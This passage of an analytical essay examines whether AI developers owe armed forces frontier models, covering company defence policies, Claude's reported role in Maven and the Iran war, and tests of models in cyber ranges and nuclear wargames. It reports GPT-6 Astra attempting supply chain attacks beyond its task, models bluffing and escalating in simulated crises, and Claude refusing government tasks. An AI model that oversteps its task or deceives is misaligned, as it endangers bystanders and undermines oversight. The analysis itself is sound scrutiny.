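Technology companies have made similar arguments without citing Rawls. A few months after Google decided to leave Project Maven, Microsoft's *Technology and the US military* (October 2018) set out the company's reasons for staying in defence work. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that people who defend the country "need and deserve our support", and that they would have "the best technology that we create". He also argued that elected officials, Congress and the courts control the American military, so Microsoft would press them for good laws on AI instead of withdrawing from the market. Employees who objected to a project could ask to work on something else. Microsoft was bidding for a large Pentagon cloud contract at the time, so its principles and its commercial interests both favoured staying in defence work.

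OpenAI's position in 2024 excluded more military work. In a statement on 24 October, OpenAI (2024) argued that democracies should continue to lead in AI and that the technology could protect people and deter adversaries. But it forbade anyone to use its models to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons. Its examples of suitable work included helping the Pentagon's research agency DARPA with cyber defence, translating documents, improving logistics and studying how to reduce civilian harm. OpenAI thus treated supporting democratic defence as compatible with refusing to help with much of what an army does.

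In February 2025, Google's *Responsible AI* said more directly that companies, governments and organisations that share democratic values "should work together" to create AI that, among other things, supports national security. Google replaced its 2018 pledge with a promise to follow widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess case by case whether the benefits of the work "substantially outweigh potential risks".

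All three companies believed they should help defend democracies, but they disagreed about what this obliged them to sell. Even if the shared belief is correct, it is not enough to determine which company was right.

### Perfect and imperfect duties

Moral philosophers distinguish perfect duties from imperfect ones, a distinction that Immanuel Kant put in its classic form. A perfect duty requires a particular act. Someone who owes a friend $100, for example, cannot give the money to charity instead. An imperfect duty, such as helping people in need, requires a person to take a goal seriously and do a reasonable amount towards it, but leaves some choice about how, when and for whom. A doctor who volunteers at a free clinic does no wrong by declining to spend the same evening at a food bank, but someone who never helped anybody would fail in the duty.

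A commander's duty under Strawser's principle is close to a perfect duty. Particular soldiers are about to risk their lives on his orders, and they can fairly complain if he ignores a safer way to do the job. A developer has no such relationship with them. Its duty to help protect soldiers or democratic institutions looks imperfect, so the Pentagon cannot prove that a developer acted wrongly just by showing that it declined one contract or clause. The Pentagon would have to consider everything the developer does to help.

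An imperfect duty can sometimes require one specific act. If nobody else could save the town, the engineer would have to do it, and her past gifts to charity would not excuse her. If a particular developer's model were the only means of stopping an imminent attack on civilians, that developer would be in much the same position. Promises and valid laws can also make a duty specific. A supplier that has signed a contract must perform it, even if it was free not to sign.

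Defenders of a stricter duty can object that developers would abuse this freedom. Every developer might choose pleasant work, such as fixing security flaws, and leave soldiers with no help planning operations. The objection has some force, because a developer has less choice about how to help when fewer others can help and the need is more urgent. But several developers were willing to supply military planning tools in 2026, so the shortage that would justify a stricter duty had not appeared.

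Imperfect duties have to give way to perfect ones. Someone who must raise money for the poor may not steal it, and a developer may not help soldiers by taking part in the unjust killing of civilians or in an abuse of citizens' rights. The duty to help therefore gives no reason to remove a restriction that prevents such a wrong. But a developer that takes the duty seriously should reconsider any restriction that makes soldiers less safe and prevents nothing serious.

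### Four ways of helping

A duty to help could require at least four different things of a developer.

Microsoft came closest to offering to sell on any terms in 2018, when it promised the military its best technology and named no forbidden uses. An imperfect duty to help does not require developers to go that far. A doctor must care for her patients but need not prescribe whatever they ask for. The strongest reason for selling without conditions would be that an elected government, not the seller, should decide how to use the product, but a duty to help does not establish that the government has this authority.

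By July 2026, when it published new principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI had moved to selling its models for national security use on some terms. It wrote that being based in the United States gave it a "practical and civic reason" to work with American institutions, but that its duty was "to all of humanity". It would not support mass domestic surveillance, attempts to evade legal oversight, or the use of force without appropriate human judgment. The last condition could still allow some fully autonomous weapons, because OpenAI does not require a human decision on every action. People may instead decide in advance what type of target a system may attack, where, and for how long.

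A developer could limit itself to defensive work, such as helping to protect networks, hospitals and cities, and refuse to take part in attacks. OpenAI's 2024 policy was close to this, but in its 2026 principles the company rejects a general line between offence and defence because the same operation can be either, depending on its purpose and context. For instance, people can use software that finds security flaws to repair them or to exploit them. Strawser's principle does not support the line either, since soldiers who attack in a just war need protection as much as soldiers who defend a base. A developer might still prefer defensive work because it carries less risk of killing civilians, and an imperfect duty leaves it free to make that choice.

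Developers could help national defence in several ways that do not involve supplying a model for combat. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), Generous, Cook and Pruet, two of them from the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, call for a large-scale effort to find out which new threats AI could create. They point out that AI agents can generate and test a thousand new code-breaking algorithms for a few hundred dollars, so the government cannot judge the danger without making many such attempts itself. Developers could contribute staff, computing power and early access to models to this effort. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) names cyber defence and biological security as areas where AI can favour defenders.

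Testing and cyber defence would not cover everything the armed forces need. Generous and colleagues also want closer partnerships that bring frontier models into national security work. But in November 2025 they blamed the lack of access mostly on the government's shortage of computing infrastructure and its slow policy and purchasing procedures. A developer that helped solve those problems might have done more for national defence than one that only agreed to broader terms.

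### Unjust wars and abusive governments

Karp and Zamiska want the country to keep arguing about military action abroad while remaining "unflinching" in its commitment to the people it sends into danger. It makes sense to separate the two, because soldiers seldom choose their wars and can be killed as easily in a badly chosen war as in a just one.

Strawser's principle does not allow the separation, because it applies only to good goals. A safer way of carrying out an unjust attack still contributes to the attack. Strawser told UConn Today that drones would have been justified if Poland had used them against the German invasion in the Second World War, or if Kuwait had used them against the Iraqi invasion. But he doubted that most actual drone strikes were ethical, and he especially questioned the CIA's killing of suspects.

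Body armour and medical supplies mainly keep soldiers alive, so a supplier could reasonably provide them even in a war it opposed. A better rifle helps protect the soldier carrying it, but also makes that soldier more effective at killing. Frontier models can serve either purpose, so a developer that wanted to protect soldiers without strengthening an unjust campaign might supply a model for medical evacuation but not for target selection.

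Developers also have to decide before they know which wars their models will be used in. Strawser's test applies to one action at a time, but an "any lawful use" clause also covers future actions that may be lawful but unjust. A developer that accepts the clause is therefore trusting the government's future judgment as well as its present aims. That trust may be reasonable where courts and elections keep the government in check, but the principle of unnecessary risk does not require it.

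Rawls's duty makes more allowance for ordinary faults. He asked people to support institutions that are just, or "as just as it is reasonable to expect in the circumstances", so a developer could not reject all defence work because it disliked one policy. When institutions are unjust or missing, however, many philosophers turn to the second part of Rawls's definition, as Valentini (2021) notes in *The natural duty of justice in non-ideal circumstances*. On that reading, people living under an abusive government have a duty to help build something better, and supplying the government with tools for its abuses would work against that duty.

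The courts, the press and fair elections are also part of a democracy, and a developer that refuses to help an agency spy on citizens may be protecting these institutions. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2026 principles that powerful AI in the hands of any government can concentrate power, and said it might suspend or end a partnership if a partner persistently acted against those principles. It also promised to help regulators, auditors, courts and lawmakers understand and check the government's use of AI. They might need this help because, as OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* explains, a small team that reviews paper records cannot keep up with systems that work at machine speed. A developer could keep giving this help after it stopped supplying the agency under review, as long as the overseers remained independent enough to use it.

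## What frontier models do in military use and in tests

The claim that developers have a duty to supply armed forces with frontier models and the claim that a rival would gain much by ignoring safety limits on its models both assume that such models add military strength. Evidence from real operations is patchy because armed forces keep most of it secret and many officials who discuss it do so anonymously. Tests are easier to examine, but they leave out much of what makes war difficult.

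### Claude's part in the Maven Smart System

A frontier model performs only some of the functions of Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by the Washington think tank CSIS, the system gathers satellite images, drone video, radar signals and other intelligence on a single map. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Computer-vision software, a separate kind of AI that recognises objects in pictures, marks possible targets. A user can pick one, compare the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack from the same screen.

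Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that language models help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action, and that they can find patterns in thousands of the vision software's detections. Maven includes Claude, as Karp indicated when he told reporters in March 2026 that Palantir's products "are integrated with Anthropic".

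How much Claude added is less clear. The most impressive figure for Maven comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, when a cell of about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of an Iraq war cell that had relied on more than 2,000. That hundredfold saving in staff came before Palantir added Claude in late 2024, so other parts of the system must account for nearly all of it. An unnamed official at the geospatial agency told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Outsiders can't check this claim without knowing what the official measured.

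### Iran and Venezuela

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, a day after Trump's order against Anthropic, so Claude was still in Maven. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites the White House's count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. CSIS puts the number of targets in the first 24 hours at more than 1,000, ten times what was possible before Maven.

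Named officials have confirmed that Maven helped. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it combined intelligence, identified the unit best placed to strike each target and produced attack plans. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, credited "a variety of advanced AI tools" with sifting data in seconds.

Claude's own role is known only from press reports, which rely largely on unnamed sources. The Washington Post and the Guardian, as summarised by the AI news site The Decoder, reported that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. It also reportedly recommended weapons, taking account of stocks, and assessed the legal grounds for strikes. Bloomberg's sources called Claude central to the system, according to Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets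 in first 24 hours*. These accounts describe Maven as a whole, so they don't show whether a given suggestion came from Claude, the vision software or Palantir's own programs.

A count of targets is also a poor measure of military strength. Hitting 1,000 targets in a day takes many aircraft, missiles and crews, and planners may have known about some of the targets for years. The count does not show how many of the targets analysts would have missed without Maven, or how many were worth hitting. The White House said all were legitimate military targets, but journalists reported that civilian buildings were destroyed.

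Even less is public about the operation that captured Venezuela's President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. According to CSIS, news reports described the Pentagon using Claude in the operation through an unspecified Palantir system. Claude's role is unknown and could have been anything from summarizing background reports to helping plan the raid. The operation is therefore evidence that the military wanted Claude, but not that Claude made the raid more likely to succeed.

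### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. Klare writes that more than 170 people died, most of them children. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

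Within two weeks, the New York Times reported that US military investigators had preliminarily found the US responsible and that the strike had relied on outdated targeting data. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treated this as a failure to take all feasible precautions. The school had once been part of a military base, and US intelligence maps did not show that its use had changed. Officials attributed the error to people and told the Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused it.

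Later reports gave AI a larger role, though they too relied on unnamed officials. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) recounted a July CNN report in which three sources said senior officers had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. In September, Bloomberg reported that an unreleased Pentagon review had identified flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) relayed the review's findings, but its headline mentions only AI among the four causes.

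The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing its inquiry. An official said, in an account carried by Egypt Independent, that Central Command received the independent investigators' findings in April. In May its commander told Congress that the full investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). The findings were still unpublished in late October. David Petraeus, a retired general, said that month that he believed a human had made the final decision. It is not known whether Claude had anything to do with the recommendation.

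The early and late accounts are compatible. Software that works from an old map will list a school as a military building, and people who trust the list may not look at a newer photograph. A more capable model would make the same mistake if it had only the old map, but it might detect the discrepancy if it also had a recent image. Central Command seems to have drawn this conclusion. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that it has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. How well the new checks work is unknown.

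### The models that replaced Claude

There is little evidence yet about how the military versions of ChatGPT and Grok perform. When Michael praised them in September, he talked about what Maven's users liked and how fast the models ran, but did not mention accuracy. The contracts that Biddle obtained list aims such as to "enhance military decision making", but these aims are not evidence of how well the models perform.

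Officials who use GenAI.mil gave Vincent mixed accounts on condition of anonymity. One refuses to look at any work that staff have not run through AI at least once. Another, who pays for Claude at home, said they can do in 20 minutes there what takes four hours on government systems. That official blamed the way the Pentagon had set up the platform, which did not let users build agents or connect it to their email. If that experience is typical, an armed force can have several frontier models and still get little value from them.

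### Breaking into a hardened network

Cyber operations provide the clearest evidence that frontier models can do something an armed force wants. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. Its earlier ranges each contained a weak path for models to find. For the tests in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute spent five months building a company network with stronger defences and no planted way in. The security firm SpecterOps helped with the work and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Three OpenAI models then tried to take over the network without human help.

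| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its ranges before. Progress had been fast. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish one of the institute's easier ranges, a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

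The test was easier than a real attack in some important ways. No security team was watching the network, whereas defenders at a real company would have had a median of 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra and lock it out. A setup error gave the models extra access at the start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), so they might have succeeded less often without it. The institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same results.

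Even the perfect score doesn't show that the model would always succeed, because a model that succeeded in 78 percent of attempts would still have about a 5 percent chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. More importantly, all the runs attacked the same network. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports tests on a variety of real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, but none in the "Elite" category. GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14 and 17 percent in each of the first three categories and also failed every elite challenge.

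These results are still strong enough to matter to an armed force. A model meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber ability if it can, for instance, devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. The AI Security Institute said its findings supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet this threshold. At $168 an attempt, an attacker can afford many failures, although a failed attack on another state's network may alert the target and provoke retaliation.

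Britain is also exploring how to use frontier models to protect public bodies, according to the UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab*. Whether attackers or defenders gain more will probably depend on how quickly defenders can fix the flaws the models find.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A model could still influence such a decision by drafting the options or summarising the intelligence, so researchers have tested how models behave in imaginary crises.

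In 2024, in one of the best-known early experiments, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented countries in a wargame. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) recounts that most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a similar experiment with newer models and a more elaborate game.

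Payne, of King's College London, had Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced their intentions, and could lie about them. The program occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one to simulate accidents and unauthorised actions.

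There were 21 games. Each pair of models played six, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, so every model took a side 14 times. Payne reports percentages, which correspond to these counts out of 14:

| Step reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear alerts, posturing or demonstrations | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 12 | 11 | 9 |
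| Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| All-out nuclear war | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Only Gemini chose all-out war; both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from the accident rule. Both sides made nuclear signals in 95 percent of Payne's games, but that figure does not measure nuclear use. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with a deadline. However, the deadlines came with different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

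Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, found much less escalation using separate multiple-choice questions. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. The researchers varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts, and eight models answered each one five times. In the scenarios about escalation, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of its answers and threatened to use them in 8 to 22 percent.

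Both studies used GPT-5.2, so differences between models can't fully explain the gap. Part of it arises because a small chance on each turn adds up over a game. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 2 percent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would have a 28 percent chance of using one at least once over 16 turns. The rest of the gap may come from facing an opponent that keeps escalating, or from playing a game that somebody has to win.

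The most troubling finding for a military adviser is that the models often answered the same question differently. They gave the same answer in all five attempts on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some attempts and a non-nuclear one in others. The models also chose nuclear threats or use more often when advising North Korea (31 percent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 percent), though Jensen and colleagues note that some such differences may reflect the countries' actual nuclear doctrines.

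Neither study can show how likely a model is to start a war. Real advisers can ask for more information, talk to allies or send a private message, but the multiple-choice questions did not offer those options. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison. Payne cites an earlier study that did, which simulated a non-nuclear crisis between the United States and China and found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts. None of these experiments tested what a president or general would do after reading a model's advice.

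### Errors, refusals and agents that go too far

A model can be unreliable for an armed force in several ways, one of which is refusing tasks. To a commander, a refusal at a bad moment is a failure, even if the model is behaving as its developer intended. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic and found that restrictions built into Claude had stopped it from performing tasks for government users more than once. The court also described a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation already under way.

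The opposite problem is an agent that does more than its instructions allow. OpenAI presents GPT-6 Astra as good at respecting the boundaries of a task, but independent testers found it overstepping them, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. In a supply chain attack, an intruder tampers with software that other people rely on. Gooding writes for Socket, which sells protection against such attacks. In a military cyber operation, an agent that overstepped in this way could damage a hospital or a neutral country's network it was not authorised to touch.

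Models can also misidentify objects. Maven's software identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. Air Force Times reported these figures from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. The figures are old and measure computer vision, not a frontier model. But Claude's suggestions in Maven drew partly on the vision software's detections, and a language model that starts from a mistaken detection will reach a wrong conclusion even if it reasons well.

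### How closely people check

The usual answer to these problems is to have a person make the final decision, but this helps only if the person examines the model's advice instead of merely approving it. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's advice too much. Nilza Amaral, of the British think tank Chatham House, worries that it could turn the approval of targets into "a mere formality".

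Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested the tendency to trust AI too much in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with help from either an AI or a human adviser. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public, so trained officers may do better. But a short introductory course could leave soldiers with the level of knowledge at which over-trust was worst.

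Sankar claims that one person can now plan 1,000 strikes in four hours, which is about 14 seconds per strike. Nobody can check in 14 seconds whether a building is still a barracks, so other people would have to check before or after the planning, and they would need much more time.

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, 50 of them mistakes. Careful reviewers who catch 80 percent of the mistakes would let 10 through. If reviewers are hurried or too trusting and catch only 40 percent, they would let 30 through, so the same software would lead to three times as many mistaken strikes.

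### Which uses the evidence supports

The evidence is most favourable where people can check a model's work before it does harm. For example, they can compare a summary with the original report or correct a supply plan before the trucks leave. Finding flaws in one's own software is a particularly good fit because people can test whether a suspected flaw is real. The case for offensive cyber operations is almost as strong on ability but weaker on control, given GPT-6 Astra's tendency to overstep its task and the lack of public tests against active defenders.

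There is good evidence that Maven as a whole makes targeting much faster, but little evidence that Claude improved the choice of targets. An army that wants the speed without more strikes like the one on Minab would have to use some of the time it saves to check targets against recent intelligence, with people who have not already accepted the software's answer. The models tested so far are poorly suited to giving advice in a nuclear crisis, because their answers vary too much from one attempt to the next and a leader may have no chance to correct a mistake.

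None of these operations or tests involved a frontier model choosing and attacking targets without human approval, so they give no reason to think that lifting Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare would add military strength. Anthropic's other ban, on mass surveillance of Americans, may deprive the government of a real capability, because mass surveillance consists largely of sorting and connecting huge amounts of information, which is close to what Claude reportedly did well in Maven. Anyone who defends that ban therefore has to rely on citizens' rights rather than on the model's weaknesses.

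## Who should set the limits, the government or the supplier

One of the Pentagon's main complaints about Anthropic's two limits was that a company had set them. On 27 February 2026 Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He wrote that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". About an hour earlier, Trump had posted that Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to obey its terms of service "instead of our Constitution".

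### The argument from democratic authority

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, put the complaint more calmly. It filed the only outside brief supporting the government before the D.C. Circuit. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, summarises the brief as arguing that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. Step by step, the argument runs:

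1. In a democracy, elected officials and the people who answer to them should decide how the country fights.
2. A supplier that forbids a lawful military use takes part of that decision for itself.
3. Nobody elected the supplier, and voters cannot remove it.
4. Therefore suppliers should accept "any lawful use" and leave any further limits to the government.

Almost everyone in the dispute, including Amodei, accepts the first premise. But legislators are elected officials too, and the US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, fund the armed forces and make rules for them. The premise therefore supports limits set by Congress just as well as it supports Hegseth's freedom from a supplier's limits.

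The third premise is true, but nobody elected the companies that accepted the clause either. Those companies decide what their models can do and how much to charge for them, and these decisions also affect how the armed forces fight.

The conclusion that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" follows only with the further premise that a supplier's limit leaves officials with no real choice. Officials can use their authority to reject a supplier's terms and buy from someone else, as the Pentagon did, or to agree to the terms, as it did in July 2025 when it signed a contract with Anthropic that left the two limits in place.

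Developers' own predictions make that premise more plausible. Amodei warned in a January 2026 essay that AI could lead to "AI-enabled totalitarianism". If the technology is that powerful, a few executives who control it are also a danger to democracy, and a government can hardly treat their terms as an ordinary software licence. The same prediction is also a reason to limit the executive branch's use of the technology, which is one argument for involving Congress.

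### When a limit works as a veto

Thayer accepts that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business", but he objects to one that becomes embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". He argues that a supplier creates an operational risk if it can withhold a critical technology, alter it or attach conditions to it, even if it has no intent to sabotage.

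Dependence gives a supplier power. The Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude, and a commander at war cannot wait that long. The complaint would therefore be strong against a supplier that added a new limit after the armed forces had come to rely on its product. But the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always contained both bans. The Pentagon, not Anthropic, asked to change the terms.

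Elon Musk came closer to exercising a true veto in 2022, when he refused an emergency request for his company, SpaceX, to extend its Starlink internet service to the coast of Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to use it to attack the Russian fleet. He later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Musk was deciding about a particular operation when a government wanted to carry it out. If a supplier instead announces a limit before the sale, officials have time to plan around it and the supplier has no say in individual operations.

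In his memorandum of 2 March 2026, which gave the Pentagon's reasons for designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, Michael claimed that the company had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that he was referring to a meeting on 4 December 2025. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said at the meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to depart from one of the two limits. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to restrict operational decisions except through its usage policy.

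If Michael's account of the meeting is right, Anthropic was offering more flexibility, but in a way that would have made its limit more like a veto. Officers would have had to phone an executive during an operation and wait for an exception, whereas a flat ban requires no decision from the supplier at that point. A supplier that wants some flexibility without making such decisions could let officials invoke an exception themselves and report it afterwards.

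The government has since dealt with some of the danger through its contracts. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which sets policy for AI in defence and intelligence. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), it requires contracts to bar suppliers from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval. Agency heads must also end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policy. A ban on switching off a model protects troops who depend on that model, and a supplier could accept this term while still prohibiting mass surveillance.

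The authority argument would be much stronger if every frontier developer refused the same lawful use. A handful of companies would then have decided a matter of national policy, and officials could not get around the decision by changing supplier. That did not happen in 2026 because the other developers were willing to sign.

### What "lawful" means for autonomous weapons

The effect of an "any lawful use" clause depends on what the law forbids. For autonomous weapons, the main American rule is Directive 3000.09, a policy the Pentagon wrote and can change without Congress.

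The Pentagon first issued its directive on autonomy in weapons systems in November 2012. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, which it originally defined as needing no "further intervention by a human operator" once activated, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. The January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that commanders and operators must also take appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.

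A person can exercise "appropriate" human judgment without deciding on each attack. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, who explains that a person may assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon that can then operate by itself. For example, an officer might release drones over a stretch of desert to destroy any enemy tank they find in the next six hours. That could satisfy the directive but would violate a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

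The directive relies mainly on review by senior officials. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. Before the armed forces use it, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for an "urgent military need". Michael, who pressed Anthropic to drop its ban, holds the research and engineering post, so he is also one of the three officials who decide whether an autonomous weapon may go into development.

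Congress requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, and give written notice of any waiver within 30 days. These duties inform Congress of decisions but do not prevent them. The public learns even less, since the Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

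NSPM-11 gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive, and told him to review it every year. There are good reasons to revise it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need an update because people cannot agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. But a supplier that signs an "any lawful use" clause accepts the present rule and any future version the customer writes.

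### Three reasons for a limit

Suppliers can have different reasons for restricting a lawful use, and the authority argument applies more strongly to some than to others. Anthropic gave at least three reasons for its two limits.

| Reason | Anthropic's version | What would remove the reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model is not reliable enough | Claude cannot yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare safely | Tests showing that it can |
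| The law has not caught up | AI allows surveillance that existing law was not written to address | A considered decision by Congress |
| The use is wrong even if lawful | Democracies must not turn AI against their own citizens | Only a change in moral judgment |

A supplier that sets a limit should say which reason it is relying on, because the reason determines when the limit should end. If Anthropic banned the use of Claude in autonomous weapons only because Claude made mistakes, it would have to lift the ban once a better model passed suitable tests.

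### When the model is not reliable enough

In emails to Michael, Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. On 15 January 2026 he described Anthropic's proposed restrictions in detail and wrote that they came from the company's knowledge of "how these particular models behave", including the characteristic ways they fail. He said that Anthropic was not second-guessing the Pentagon's operational expertise.

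An election gives officials the right to decide whether a risk is worth taking, but it does not determine how large the risk is. The government's better argument is that it can measure the risk itself. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each Claude model before approving it, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the tests. Hegseth also told Anthropic on 24 February that its concerns were "understandable" but that the Pentagon's many other suppliers had never raised them. Their silence is weak evidence, because a company that hopes for a contract has little reason to volunteer doubts about its product.

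Anthropic sees how Claude fails in training and in commercial use but cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude to do, while the Pentagon knows the conditions in which it would use the model. The developer should therefore disclose the failures it knows about, and the Pentagon should test for them. That depends on the Pentagon having enough testers, but its latest budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

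For many reliability limits, a supplier can reasonably warn the buyer instead of banning a use. A helicopter's manufacturer, for example, states a maximum load but leaves a commander to decide whether to exceed it to evacuate wounded soldiers. A warning is less suitable when the people at risk are civilians on the ground, who have not accepted the danger and cannot hold the commander to account. A supplier that expects its product to kill bystanders by mistake has a reason to withhold it for that use, even if the buyer is willing to accept the risk.

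An agreed standard could resolve some of these disputes. A bill from Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, would allow an exception to its rules on autonomous weapons only in extraordinary circumstances, and only if the system's error rate was no higher than that of trained human operators doing similar work. If operators attacked the wrong object in 10 of 500 engagements, a model that did so in 15 would fail the error-rate test, and a later version that did so in 8 would pass. A supplier whose only objection was reliability would then have little reason to object, provided the tests covered bad weather and an enemy trying to deceive the system.

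### When the law has not caught up

Amodei gave a different reason for the ban on mass surveillance in his emails. He wrote that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in watching Americans, and that legislators did not have such surveillance in mind when they wrote the existing law. He also thought Claude might be unreliable and collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

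Two civil liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), supported the point about the law before the D.C. Circuit. ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) accompanies a brief that identifies four gaps:

- Federal statutes do not stop agencies from buying data about Americans that they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to obtain.
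- Intelligence agencies take a narrow view of how far the Constitution protects data that is publicly available or that people have shared with companies.
- The government regularly uses loopholes in privacy laws to justify sweeping surveillance.
- The means of enforcing existing protections are weak and open to abuse.

Location data shows how the first two gaps work together. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to get long-term location records from a phone company. Many phone apps collect similar information, which data brokers sell. In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for data it bought.

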